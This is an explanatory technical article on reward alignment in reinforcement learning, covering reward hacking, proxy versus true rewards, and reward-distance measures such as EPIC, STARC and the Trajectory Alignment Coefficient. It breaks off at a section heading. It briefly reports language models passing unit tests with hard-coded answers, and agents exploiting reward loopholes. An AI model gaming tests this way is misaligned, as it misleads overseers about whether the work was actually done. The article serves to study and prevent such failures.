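# Reward alignment: correcting an inaccurate reward function so that it fits the intended task

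## What it means to align a reward function with a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from scores. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces the numbers. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way, and in each case the agent learns whatever scores well, whether or not the engineers intended it. Reward alignment takes an existing reward function that describes the intended task inaccurately and adjusts it to describe the task better.

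Much of the field assumes the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Even if the hypothesis holds, somebody still has to find the reward function that fits the intended task, and first attempts are often wrong.

### A robot arm and a door

For example, a robot arm might have to open a door. At each time step, the arm's program receives a description of the current state, such as the positions of the arm's joints and the door handle, and chooses an action, which is a small movement. Its rule for choosing is its policy. The full sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory. In this example, the reward is 1 at the step when the door opens, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. Researchers call this a sparse reward.

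The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, an arm that opens the door at step 50 gets a return of 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, and one that opens it at step 100 gets about 0.37. The discount is therefore part of the task description, since here it favors speed and the rewards of 1 and 0 alone do not. One policy may produce different trajectories on different runs, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over those runs.

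This reward is close to what most people mean by "open the door", but it is hard to learn from. An untrained arm flails about without opening the door, so every run scores zero. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) adopts a distinction from earlier work between using reward to define the task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent find its way there. Engineers who need the bread crumbs often look for a denser source of reward. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text together and can score how well a camera image fits a written instruction. On the door task, the arm that learned from these scores moved towards the place where its gripper would be once the door was open, but never touched the handle.

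### The task, the true reward and the proxy

The target task is what the people responsible for the arm want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. Here, they presumably want it to open the door without pulling off the handle or hitting anyone. The true reward is the reward function that would express this task exactly. The proxy reward is the reward function in use, which here is the image score.

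Outside experiments, the true reward is usually unknown. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a paper on learning rewards from people's judgements, separates two cases. If a known reward function generates the person's preferences, researchers can measure the agent's performance against it. If there is no such function, "all we can do is qualitatively evaluate" the agent, and this is the case where the method would be useful in practice. Exact measurements of how close a corrected reward is to the true one therefore tend to come from tasks where the experimenters chose the true reward.

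A task may also have no true reward. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who decides what she wants from a learner, Bob, and then looks for a reward function that conveys it. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each form includes tasks with no matching Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current step. In one example with two states and two actions, Alice accepts any policy that takes action 1 in at least one state. Any Markov reward that makes all three acceptable policies equally optimal also makes the unacceptable one (action 2 in both states) optimal. She can avoid this problem by letting the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beats the unacceptable one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with several objectives, tasks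 in which the designer cares about risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. If a task has no Markov reward, correcting an ordinary reward function can bring it closer to the task but cannot make it fit exactly.

Reward hacking is scoring well under the proxy reward while doing badly at the target task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a robot cleaning a three-room house, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans just the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although their true returns are 1 and 2. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable when they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If the proxy instead rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom,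 it is still wrong because it omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the true ranking of two cleaning plans, so raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that if the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. An imperfect correction therefore leaves room for hacking in principle. Their definition of unhackability is deliberately strict, since it covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no real training run would visit.

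### What "more accurate" could mean

Fu and colleagues define reward alignment as adjusting an initially inaccurate reward function so that it characterises a target task more accurately. They had in mind a small trainable addition to the vision-language model, but the definition fits any method. It does not specify what "more accurate" means or what evidence should represent the task.

In the simplest sense, a proxy reward is accurate if it gives each step nearly the same value as the true reward would. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" of this kind as the true reward minus the proxy reward. But doubling every reward changes the values without changing which behaviour scores highest. For this reason, the survey calls a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ranking given by the true reward.

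In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, W. Bradley Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, says that a perfectly aligned reward function ranks both outcomes and gambles over outcomes as the human stakeholder does. A reward function can rank the outcomes correctly but not the gambles. For example, if a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, the three outcomes are in the right order. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That ranks it above staying parked, though few people would accept a car that crashes so often.

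Other researchers consider only which policy a reward function ranks highest. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, count a proxy as misspecified when the best policy under the proxy earns less true return than the best policy possible. The difference is that policy's regret. A reward function can therefore rank worse behaviours in any order and still pass, provided it ranks the best behaviour first. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, consider this too limited, particularly when the agent learns while doing the task, because its behaviour before it reaches the best policy then matters too.

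A more accurate reward can also be worse to train on. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy gradient, the usual method for training language models with reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the method makes an output more likely when it scores above the current average, and the push is stronger for outputs the model already produces often. A common but mediocre output can therefore gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. If a proxy reward wrongly gives that output a low score, it prevents the stall, and the true reward can rise faster than it would if the model were trained on the true reward itself. The proof covers a simplified setting with a single input and exact gradients. In experiments on real language models, the paper's measures of reward quality, which are based on this analysis, usually predicted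 training results better than ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

If a reward function is meant to characterise a task, it seems better to judge its accuracy by whether it ranks behaviours correctly than by the exact values it assigns, because people can say which of two behaviours they prefer but can rarely put a number on either. Whether an accurate reward function also helps an agent learn depends on the agent and the training method, and has to be tested.

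Fu and colleagues use the sparse success reward as their evidence of the intended task, and say it characterises the task "to a great extent". It does not do so completely, because an arm that opens the door by wrenching the frame apart also receives a reward of 1. The success signal is therefore also a proxy, though a better one than the image score, and a reward corrected to fit it will omit the same parts of the task.

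### Other uses of the phrase

Fu and colleagues use "reward alignment" to mean a process applied to a reward function. Muslimani and colleagues use it to mean the degree to which a reward function preserves human preferences, which they measure with a rank correlation they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) treat it as a property that a learned reward may or may not have. A person verifies this alignment by examining explanations of the reward, and improves it where a test fails. These senses are compatible, since successfully aligning a reward function raises its degree of alignment. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) joins them by turning a version of the coefficient into a training objective for reward models, which are trained models that serve as reward functions.

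In research on image generators, "reward alignment" can instead mean adapting the generator to a fixed reward function. *TILT* (2026) has the phrase in its full title, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) calls the same thing "reward tilting". This operation shifts a pretrained generator's outputs so that high-scoring samples become more likely.

### Designing a reward, and training on one

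Correcting a reward function also differs from designing one from nothing. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts with a task described in ordinary language and no draft reward function. For a driving task, the designer lists aims such as avoiding tolls, asks why each one matters until a more basic aim appears (minimising cost), and chooses a measurement to represent it (the price of the trip). The designer then discards redundant measurements and sets the weights of the rest by asking a person to choose between invented trajectories. The answers narrow the possible weights to a small region, and the number of questions grows roughly linearly with the number of measurements. The procedure assumes that a weighted sum can express the task and that the designer can tell which measurements influence which others.

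Correcting a draft reward function can be easier than writing a new one because most of the draft may already be right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a hand-written reward can train a very bad policy but need changes on only a few transitions (single steps from one state to the next). *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to rewards that come from demonstrations: the evidence only has to identify a region of states where the current reward should change, not specify a whole new reward. This advantage disappears if the draft is wrong nearly everywhere. In practice, reward design and reward correction also overlap. When Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error, which means training an agent, watching it,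 and editing the reward. From the second round onwards, they were correcting an existing reward.

Aligning a reward function is different from training a policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve, which is the reward function's part, from learning how to achieve it, which is the policy's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for language models, includes both. Developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. They then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The second stage doesn't change the reward model, so more training at that stage can't correct its errors. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation makes the problem worse, because it drives the language model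 towards unusual outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered.

The division helps diagnose failures. When an arm fails to open the door, its reward may be bad or it may have learned badly. If its proxy return is high, the reward is probably at fault. With a low return, the first thing to check is the training, and a sparse success reward can produce this result even when it is nearly accurate.

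### Where inaccurate rewards come from

Many reward functions are handwritten formulas. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for autonomous driving and found nine for which they could compare a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays safely parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. This can happen if a function gives +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a collision, since four good stretches and a crash total 3, while staying parked earns 0. The automatic checkers that score language models on mathematics and programming can also reward bad solutions. Shang and colleagues note that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites language models that passed unit tests with hard-coded answers instead of working code.

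Language models now write reward functions too, as program code. *CRAFT* (2025), a system for coordinating several robots, has a built-in process for revising reward functions that fail. A vision-language model receives the failed function, the training results and a description of the failure, and produces advice that a language model uses to write the next version.

Other rewards are learned from data, either demonstrations or people's preferences, and their errors are harder to see. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses one such error. People often rate a situation highly because it leads to something good. A reward model fitted to these ratings may then reward the situation itself, such as having a hand on the door handle, even if the door is never opened. The paper proves, for a small constructed example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can produce a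 policy that performs very badly under the true reward.

Finally, a reward can be a score from a pretrained model, such as the one that misled the door-opening arm. *RoboReward* (2026) reports errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data and designed to estimate progress on physical tasks. When judging whether a robot had pulled out a drawer, the model gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the drawer stayed shut and 2 out of 5 to a run in which it opened.

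### What can correct them

A success signal is the easiest evidence to collect where a sensor or simulator can detect the result. It covers only how a run ends, and it provides no positive examples until the agent first succeeds. Comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories or answers is better, take more labour but can cover anything the person notices, even if that person is not good at the task. Leike and colleagues base their whole programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. A comparison does not show how much better one behaviour is than the other.

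Demonstrations require someone who can already do the task reasonably well, and they give no direct information about situations the demonstrator never entered. Explanations can cover some of those situations. In the work of Mahmud and colleagues, the agent reports how much each feature of a state contributes to its reward, so a person can spot a feature with the wrong weight before the agent meets a case where the error would show. That person must be able to reason about features, which is more than comparisons require. People can also state rules directly. In the *Alignment Flywheel* work, operators can provide rules, including ones that conflict with the demonstrations on which the original reward was based.

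The starting reward and the available evidence rule out many correction methods. An engineer can edit a formula with five readable terms by hand, but not the weights of a vision-language model. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, earlier methods needed knowledge of how the person pictures the environment, corrective actions, explanations, or a proxy reward that was already nearly good enough. Their own method needs people's comparisons and a reference policy to compare the agent against, though that policy may be mediocre.

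## How to tell whether a reward function matches the task before training on it

Before correcting a reward function, an engineer needs to know how well it matches the task. The usual check is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Training takes a lot of computation, and if the agent fails, either the reward or the training may be at fault. Success shows only that the reward works in the environment where the agent ran. Testing the agent in a real car or on a hospital patient can also hurt someone.

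The alternative is to examine the reward function itself. This requires something to compare it with, which may be a known true reward or a person's judgements about behaviour, and a way of comparing them that ignores the many harmless differences.

### Differences that don't matter

Even when the true reward is known, subtracting its values from those of the proposed reward function is not a reliable test of whether the two match. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the values greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same. The values can also be nearly equal when the rankings are opposite, as happens if one copy of a reward function is multiplied by 0.001 and another by −0.001.

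Multiplying by a positive number is one harmless change. The other important one is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Engineers use it to give an agent more frequent feedback. It changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ (phi), the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. For the door-opening arm, Φ could rise as the gripper gets closer to the handle. The arm then gets a bonus for approaching the handle and loses it for retreating.

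A small example shows why shaping preserves the ranking. Take γ = 0.9 and a start state with potential 2. A high route passes through a state with potential 5, a low route passes through a state with potential 1, and both end after two steps in a state with potential 0. On the high route, the shaping terms are 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, and their discounted sum is 2.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −2. On the low route, the terms are −1.1 and −1, and their discounted sum is −1.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −2. Each intermediate potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and discounting makes the two cancel. Only the potential of the start state remains, so every run from that state loses the same amount.

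This works only if the shaping uses the agent's own discount factor, because otherwise the terms don't cancel. Even then, if a run stops after T steps, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over. It becomes negligible in very long runs, but in short ones it could reward the arm for finishing near a closed door. Giving every final state a potential of zero removes this term.

The runs being compared also have to start in the same way. Muslimani and colleagues prove that when runs go on forever, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two trajectory distributions if and only if they share a start-state distribution. A trajectory distribution gives the probability of each possible run, for example under a particular policy. Suppose a run that starts far from the door has a return of 0.4, a run that starts at the handle has a return of 0.5, and the potentials of the two start states are −1 and 0. Shaping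 adds 1 to the far run's return and nothing to the near run's, so the far run now has the higher return, 1.4 compared with 0.5.

Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless in tasks that never end, but it can change which behavior is best in tasks that can end, such as the door task, which ends when the door opens. If the engineer adds 0.1 to every step at γ = 0.99, an arm that opens the door at step 50 gets a return of about 4.6, while one that waits forever gets 10.

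According to Gleave and colleagues, rescaling and shaping are the only changes that keep the best policies the same in every possible environment. In one fixed environment, other changes can also preserve them. Suppose pushing the door leaves it open or stuck with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for open and 0 for stuck average 2, so a reward of 2 in both cases gives every policy the same expected return as before. It does change the ranking of single runs, since a run in which the door opened used to score higher than one in which it stuck. Changing the reward for a transition that can never happen also leaves expected returns the same. Skalse and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by rescaling, shaping and changes that keep the expected reward for each action in each state the same.

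### The same best policy, or the same ranking

After setting aside harmless differences, we still have to choose how closely two reward functions must agree. A weak criterion requires only that they have the same best policy, while a strong one requires that they rank all trajectory distributions in the same order.

Gleave and colleagues give a simple case where the weak criterion misleads. An agent can reach state A, B or C, and the user likes A best and C least. The learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, so the error doesn't show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst choice.

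Their grid example is subtler because every state stays reachable. One reward function marks out a path, and another puts a cliff with a penalty of −4 beside the path. If the agent always moves where it intends to, the best policy under both is to walk along the middle row. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under the cliff reward is to stay clear of the edge by taking the top row, despite a penalty of −1.

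A reward function only needs to have the same best policy as the intended task if training reliably finds that policy, the agent will work in the environment it trained in, and its behavior during training doesn't matter. Few practical projects meet all of these conditions. If training stops early, for example, the agent ends up with an imperfect policy, and the way the reward function ranks imperfect policies helps determine which one.

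Matching the whole ranking covers these cases, but it is a very demanding standard, because a reward function fails it by misranking just two policies that no one would ever run. A looser standard requires only that acceptable policies outscore unacceptable ones. In practice, the full ranking is more useful as a goal to approach than as a requirement to meet, which is one reason to measure how closely a reward function matches it and not only whether it does.

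### The parked car, and other sanity checks

The strong criterion covers trajectory distributions, and not just single trajectories, because rewards often go wrong over risk. Muslimani and colleagues also use the earlier driving example, with returns of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If the chance of a crash is q, setting out has an expected return of

10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

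This is above 0 whenever q is below 1/6, so an agent trained on this reward should choose to drive even if it expects to crash on one trip in seven.

The underlying test comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021). The engineer picks a guaranteed outcome, such as staying parked, and a risky alternative that can turn out well or badly. The engineer then finds the probability of the bad outcome at which the reward function scores the two options equally, called the indifference point, and compares it with the risk that people would accept. Knox and colleagues convert the result into distance per collision. For example, if trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, an indifference point of five successful trips per crash is equivalent to one crash every 55 kilometres.

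They applied the test to the same nine driving rewards they had checked for scoring a crash above staying parked. For comparison, they estimated how often 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash when legally drunk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards permits a crash rate 2,000 times that of the drunk teenagers. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but they do apply to the other eight.

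By the same arithmetic, a crash would need a return of about −1,000,000 for the example reward function to favor driving only when there is at most one crash in 100,000 trips. Knox and colleagues accept that an agent facing such a penalty can learn never to move, because driving really is too dangerous early in training. They suggest starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty is a temporary training aid and doesn't change the reward function that defines the task.

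This is one of eight sanity checks in their paper. The simplest, which seven of the nine functions failed, is to test whether a reward ranks two outcomes correctly when almost everyone agrees which is better. Another is to look for unsafe shaping, meaning rewards for how to act that are added without a guarantee such as the one that potential-based shaping provides. The researchers were confident that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed used rewards of this general kind, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The researchers looked closely at eight of the 13 publications, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

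Once there is some behaviour to look at, the engineer can also compare returns. For example, if a car drives in circles to keep collecting a reward for progress, the engineer can compare the return of that run with the return of the same run with the circling edited out. If the circling run has the higher return, the reward function has a loophole.

Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of these four checks as a flaw in the reward, and failure on the remaining four as a warning. The reward may omit something people care about, such as passenger comfort. It may count one thing twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car. The designer may have tuned it by trial and error, which can fit it to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Or the published description may be incomplete. Of ten papers they studied in detail, only one fully specified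 the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Without these details, a reader can't calculate returns and so can't run the other checks.

The checks take little effort, and the ones that use arithmetic need only a few imagined trajectories and some agreement about which are better. But a reward function can pass all eight checks and still be wrong, and if it fails one, the failure doesn't show how wrong it is.

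### Scoring agreement with a person's rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends the comparison of preferences into a score. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or of trajectory distributions, and says which is better or that they are equally good. The engineer then computes the expected return of each one under the reward function and its discount factor, and sorts the pairs into groups:

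- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order.
- Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number tied only under the reward.
- Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement.

Without ties, a natural score is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, (P − Q)/(P + Q). It runs from 1, when all the pairs agree, to −1, when they are all reversed. Ties complicate the denominator, because the person and the reward may separate different numbers of pairs. The person has a strict preference on P + Q + X₀ pairs, and the reward gives different returns on P + Q + Y₀ pairs. The coefficient divides by the geometric mean of the two:

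σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation from 1945. Pairs that are tied on both sides drop out.

For example, suppose four pairs agree, one disagrees and one is tied only under the reward. Then σ = (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 3/√30, or about 0.55. Ranking the tied pair correctly would have raised the score to 4/6, or 0.67, and ranking it wrongly would have lowered it to 2/6, or 0.33. Failing to distinguish two behaviours therefore lowers the score less than ranking them in the wrong order. A reward function that gives every trajectory the same return has no score, because the denominator is zero.

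The coefficient depends only on order, so positive rescaling leaves it unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, again for runs that never end, shaping also leaves it unchanged if and only if the two members of each compared pair share a start-state distribution. They therefore fixed the start state when collecting runs for their experiments.

The score also depends heavily on which pairs the person compared. In the driving example, the three plain outcomes make three pairs. The reward ranks all of them correctly, so the coefficient is a perfect 1. Adding the earlier risky policy, which crashes one time in ten, makes six pairs. The same reward ranks five of them correctly but puts this policy above staying parked, so the coefficient falls to 4/6.

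Even with the gamble included, a bad reward function can get a perfect score. If a crash returned −91, the risky policy would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 91 = −0.1, just below staying parked, and all six pairs would agree. But driving would still score higher than parking at any crash risk under about 9.9%. Detecting this requires asking about a gamble with a smaller risk. The formula also weights every pair equally, so confusing a crash with a safe arrival lowers the score no more than confusing two nearly identical drives.

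Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ from one another. In their experiments they used runs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores. They also tested how many runs are necessary, in a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. They computed the coefficient for 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and compared the results with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. The result for 12 is encouraging because a person can rank that many short runs in one sitting. However, the grid was only 4 × 4, and the preferences came from the task's own score instead of a person, so they were perfectly consistent. A robot arm can misbehave in many more ways, and 12 runs would probably miss some of them.

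### Distances from a known reward

When the true reward is known, a researcher can compare it with the proxy directly and doesn't need anyone to rank trajectories. Gleave and colleagues introduced the first method for doing this without training a policy, called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC removes the shaping from both reward functions and then measures how strongly the remaining values correlate.

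To remove the shaping, EPIC replaces each reward with a canonical, or standardised, version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over the draws. The formula takes the reward for a transition, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the state where it ends, subtracts the average reward for leaving the state where it starts, and subtracts the discounted average reward over randomly drawn transitions. If a potential raises or lowers the reward for a transition, it changes the combined average terms by the opposite amount, so its effect cancels out.

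Suppose there are only two states, away from the handle and at the handle, with one action and γ = 0.5. The original reward is 1 for moving to the handle and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward uses a potential of 4 at the handle and 0 away from it.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away to handle | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Away, staying away | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
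| Handle to away | 0 | −4 | 0.125 |
| Handle, staying there | 0 | −2 | −0.125 |

For the top row, the original reward gives 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The shaped reward gives 3 + 0.5 × (−3) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.75), which is also 0.375. The two columns of rewards describe the same task, even though they look unrelated.

EPIC then samples transitions and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the canonical values of the two reward functions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't affect the distance either.

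Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If an agent follows the best policy for the proxy, the true return it loses is at most

16K‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K is larger when the sample covers the transitions of the two best policies poorly. At zero distance the regret is zero. Otherwise the bound is loose: at γ = 0.99, the distance gets multiplied by 1,600 before K and the size of the reward come in. Its main use is to show that shrinking the distance eventually pays off.

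The measured distances are more useful to an engineer than the bound. In a maze task, policies trained on two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward itself. Policies trained on two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, did poorly. But Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions from a randomly acting agent, which rarely goes there, Mirage's distance was only 0.017, even though an agent trained on it did badly. When they added transitions from an expert, the sample covered more of the maze and the distance rose to 0.40. Like the coefficient, the distance depends on which transitions are in the sample.

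#### What the later distances change

EPIC averages over pairs of states whether or not an agent can move between them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that this is a problem for learned rewards. For example, a home robot's reward model is never trained on transitions where the robot instantly jumps across a room, so its values for them are arbitrary, yet they affect the EPIC distance. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's basic structure but draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves.

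Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC, another measure of the distance between reward functions, on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. A policy trained on a reward fitted directly to reward values had an average return of 82.3, about the same as the 82.4 from training on the true reward. A policy trained on a reward fitted to preferences had a return of 32.8. On transitions from random actions, EPIC wrongly ranked the preference-fitted reward as closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the directly fitted one. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-fitted reward and 0.050 for the directly fitted one. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD is sensitive to noise where neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, which is common in robotics when time steps are short. DARD also assumes that the environment will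 behave the same way after deployment, and they give no bound on regret.

STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version computes V(s), the expected return from each state under some fixed policy, which can simply act at random. It then replaces the reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

averaging over the next states S′ that can follow the action. The V terms cancel any shaping, and the averaging cancels the redistribution between possible next states that EPIC and DARD leave in. The method then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two.

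Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically in the given environment. They also bound regret, the true return an agent loses by switching to a policy that scores at least as well under the proxy. As a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, regret is at most a constant times the distance. For any two reward functions, some such switch also has regret of at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

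EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Its upper bound scales with the size of the reward values, which heavy shaping can inflate without changing any policy's regret. Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by defining its distance for one environment at a time. That restriction is reasonable only if the engineer knows where the agent will work.

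In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC, a modest advantage for STARC. In larger environments researchers have to estimate the distance, and the result is less reliable. On a simulated arm, a shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order is right, so an engineer could use the estimates to choose between candidates, but they are too inaccurate to certify that one is close enough.

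All of these methods need data on transitions, and real data are incomplete. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) measured the effect of missing transitions on EPIC, using reward functions that differed only by shaping and so should have had the same canonical values. The values were the same with complete data, but the standard deviation of one of them was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own distance, SRRD, adds terms that rely more on transitions the data are likely to contain, and it has its own upper bound on regret. They consider STARC somewhat self-defeating for large problems, because computing V can take about as much work as the policy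 training that these methods were meant to avoid.

### A yes or no answer

Sometimes an engineer only needs to know whether an agent is good enough to use, not the distance between reward functions. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how to test this by asking the agent questions. A policy is ε-value aligned if its return under the person's reward function is within ε of the best possible. The test is meant to sort agents into aligned and misaligned with as few questions as possible, while keeping errors within a set tolerance. The questions can be about the agent's rewards, how much it values particular states, which of two trajectories it prefers, or what it would do in a given situation.

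A short exam can show whether a reward function matches the task only under some assumption about the agent, such as rationality. A rational agent acts optimally for its own reward function, so its answers to a few well-chosen questions also determine how it will act elsewhere. An agent that learned or optimises its reward imperfectly may pass the exam and still misbehave in situations the exam did not cover.

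Verification is more useful for making a final decision about a reward function than for correcting one. If a reward function and its edited version both fail, the engineer can't tell whether the edit helped. Verification also defines alignment by performance close to that of the best policy, so it has that criterion's weaknesses when the environment changes or the agent keeps learning after deployment.

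### When nobody knows the true reward

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all measure the distance between two reward functions, so they show how close a proxy is to the task only when it is compared with the true reward. They are therefore mostly useful for benchmarks. Verification also uses the tester's reward function as the standard, although *Value Alignment Verification* includes an approximate method for testers whose values are only implicit.

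Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to use distances between reward functions when the true reward is unavailable. One way is to build a reference reward from a large set of human data and measure each candidate's distance to it. A candidate's distance to the true reward is at most its distance to the reference plus the reference's distance to the true reward, but that last distance is unknown. The other way is to train several reward models by different methods and see which ones cluster, on the theory that independent methods are unlikely to produce the same error. But models trained on the same faulty labels could well share an error and cluster too.

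Of the methods that rely on people's judgements, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the most useful for correcting a reward, because it needs no true reward and shows whether an edit improved agreement with those judgements. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* chose it for these reasons, and user studies have found that it helps practitioners pick and tune reward functions. However, it puts no limit on regret, since behaviour outside the compared pairs can be arbitrarily bad. The indifference-point test checks some of this behaviour with little effort. An engineer can calculate the risk at which the reward starts to score the dangerous option higher, and then ask people to compare gambles close to the risk that they would accept.

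## Rewriting the reward function by hand or with a language model

The most direct way to correct a reward function is to edit it, and most practitioners do this by trial and error.

Suppose the door-opening arm starts near the handle. Its reward function gives 1 for opening the door, which ends the run, and 0.05 for every step the gripper spends close to the handle. After training, the arm hovers by the handle and leaves the door shut. At γ = 0.99, hovering forever has a return of 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, while opening the door at step 50 has a return of about 2.6. The engineer raises the reward for opening to 10, which brings that return to about 8, and after retraining, the arm opens the door.

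This edit works only for some discount factors. At γ = 0.999, hovering is worth 50 and opening the door at step 50 is worth about 12, so the arm should go back to hovering.

### How practitioners go wrong

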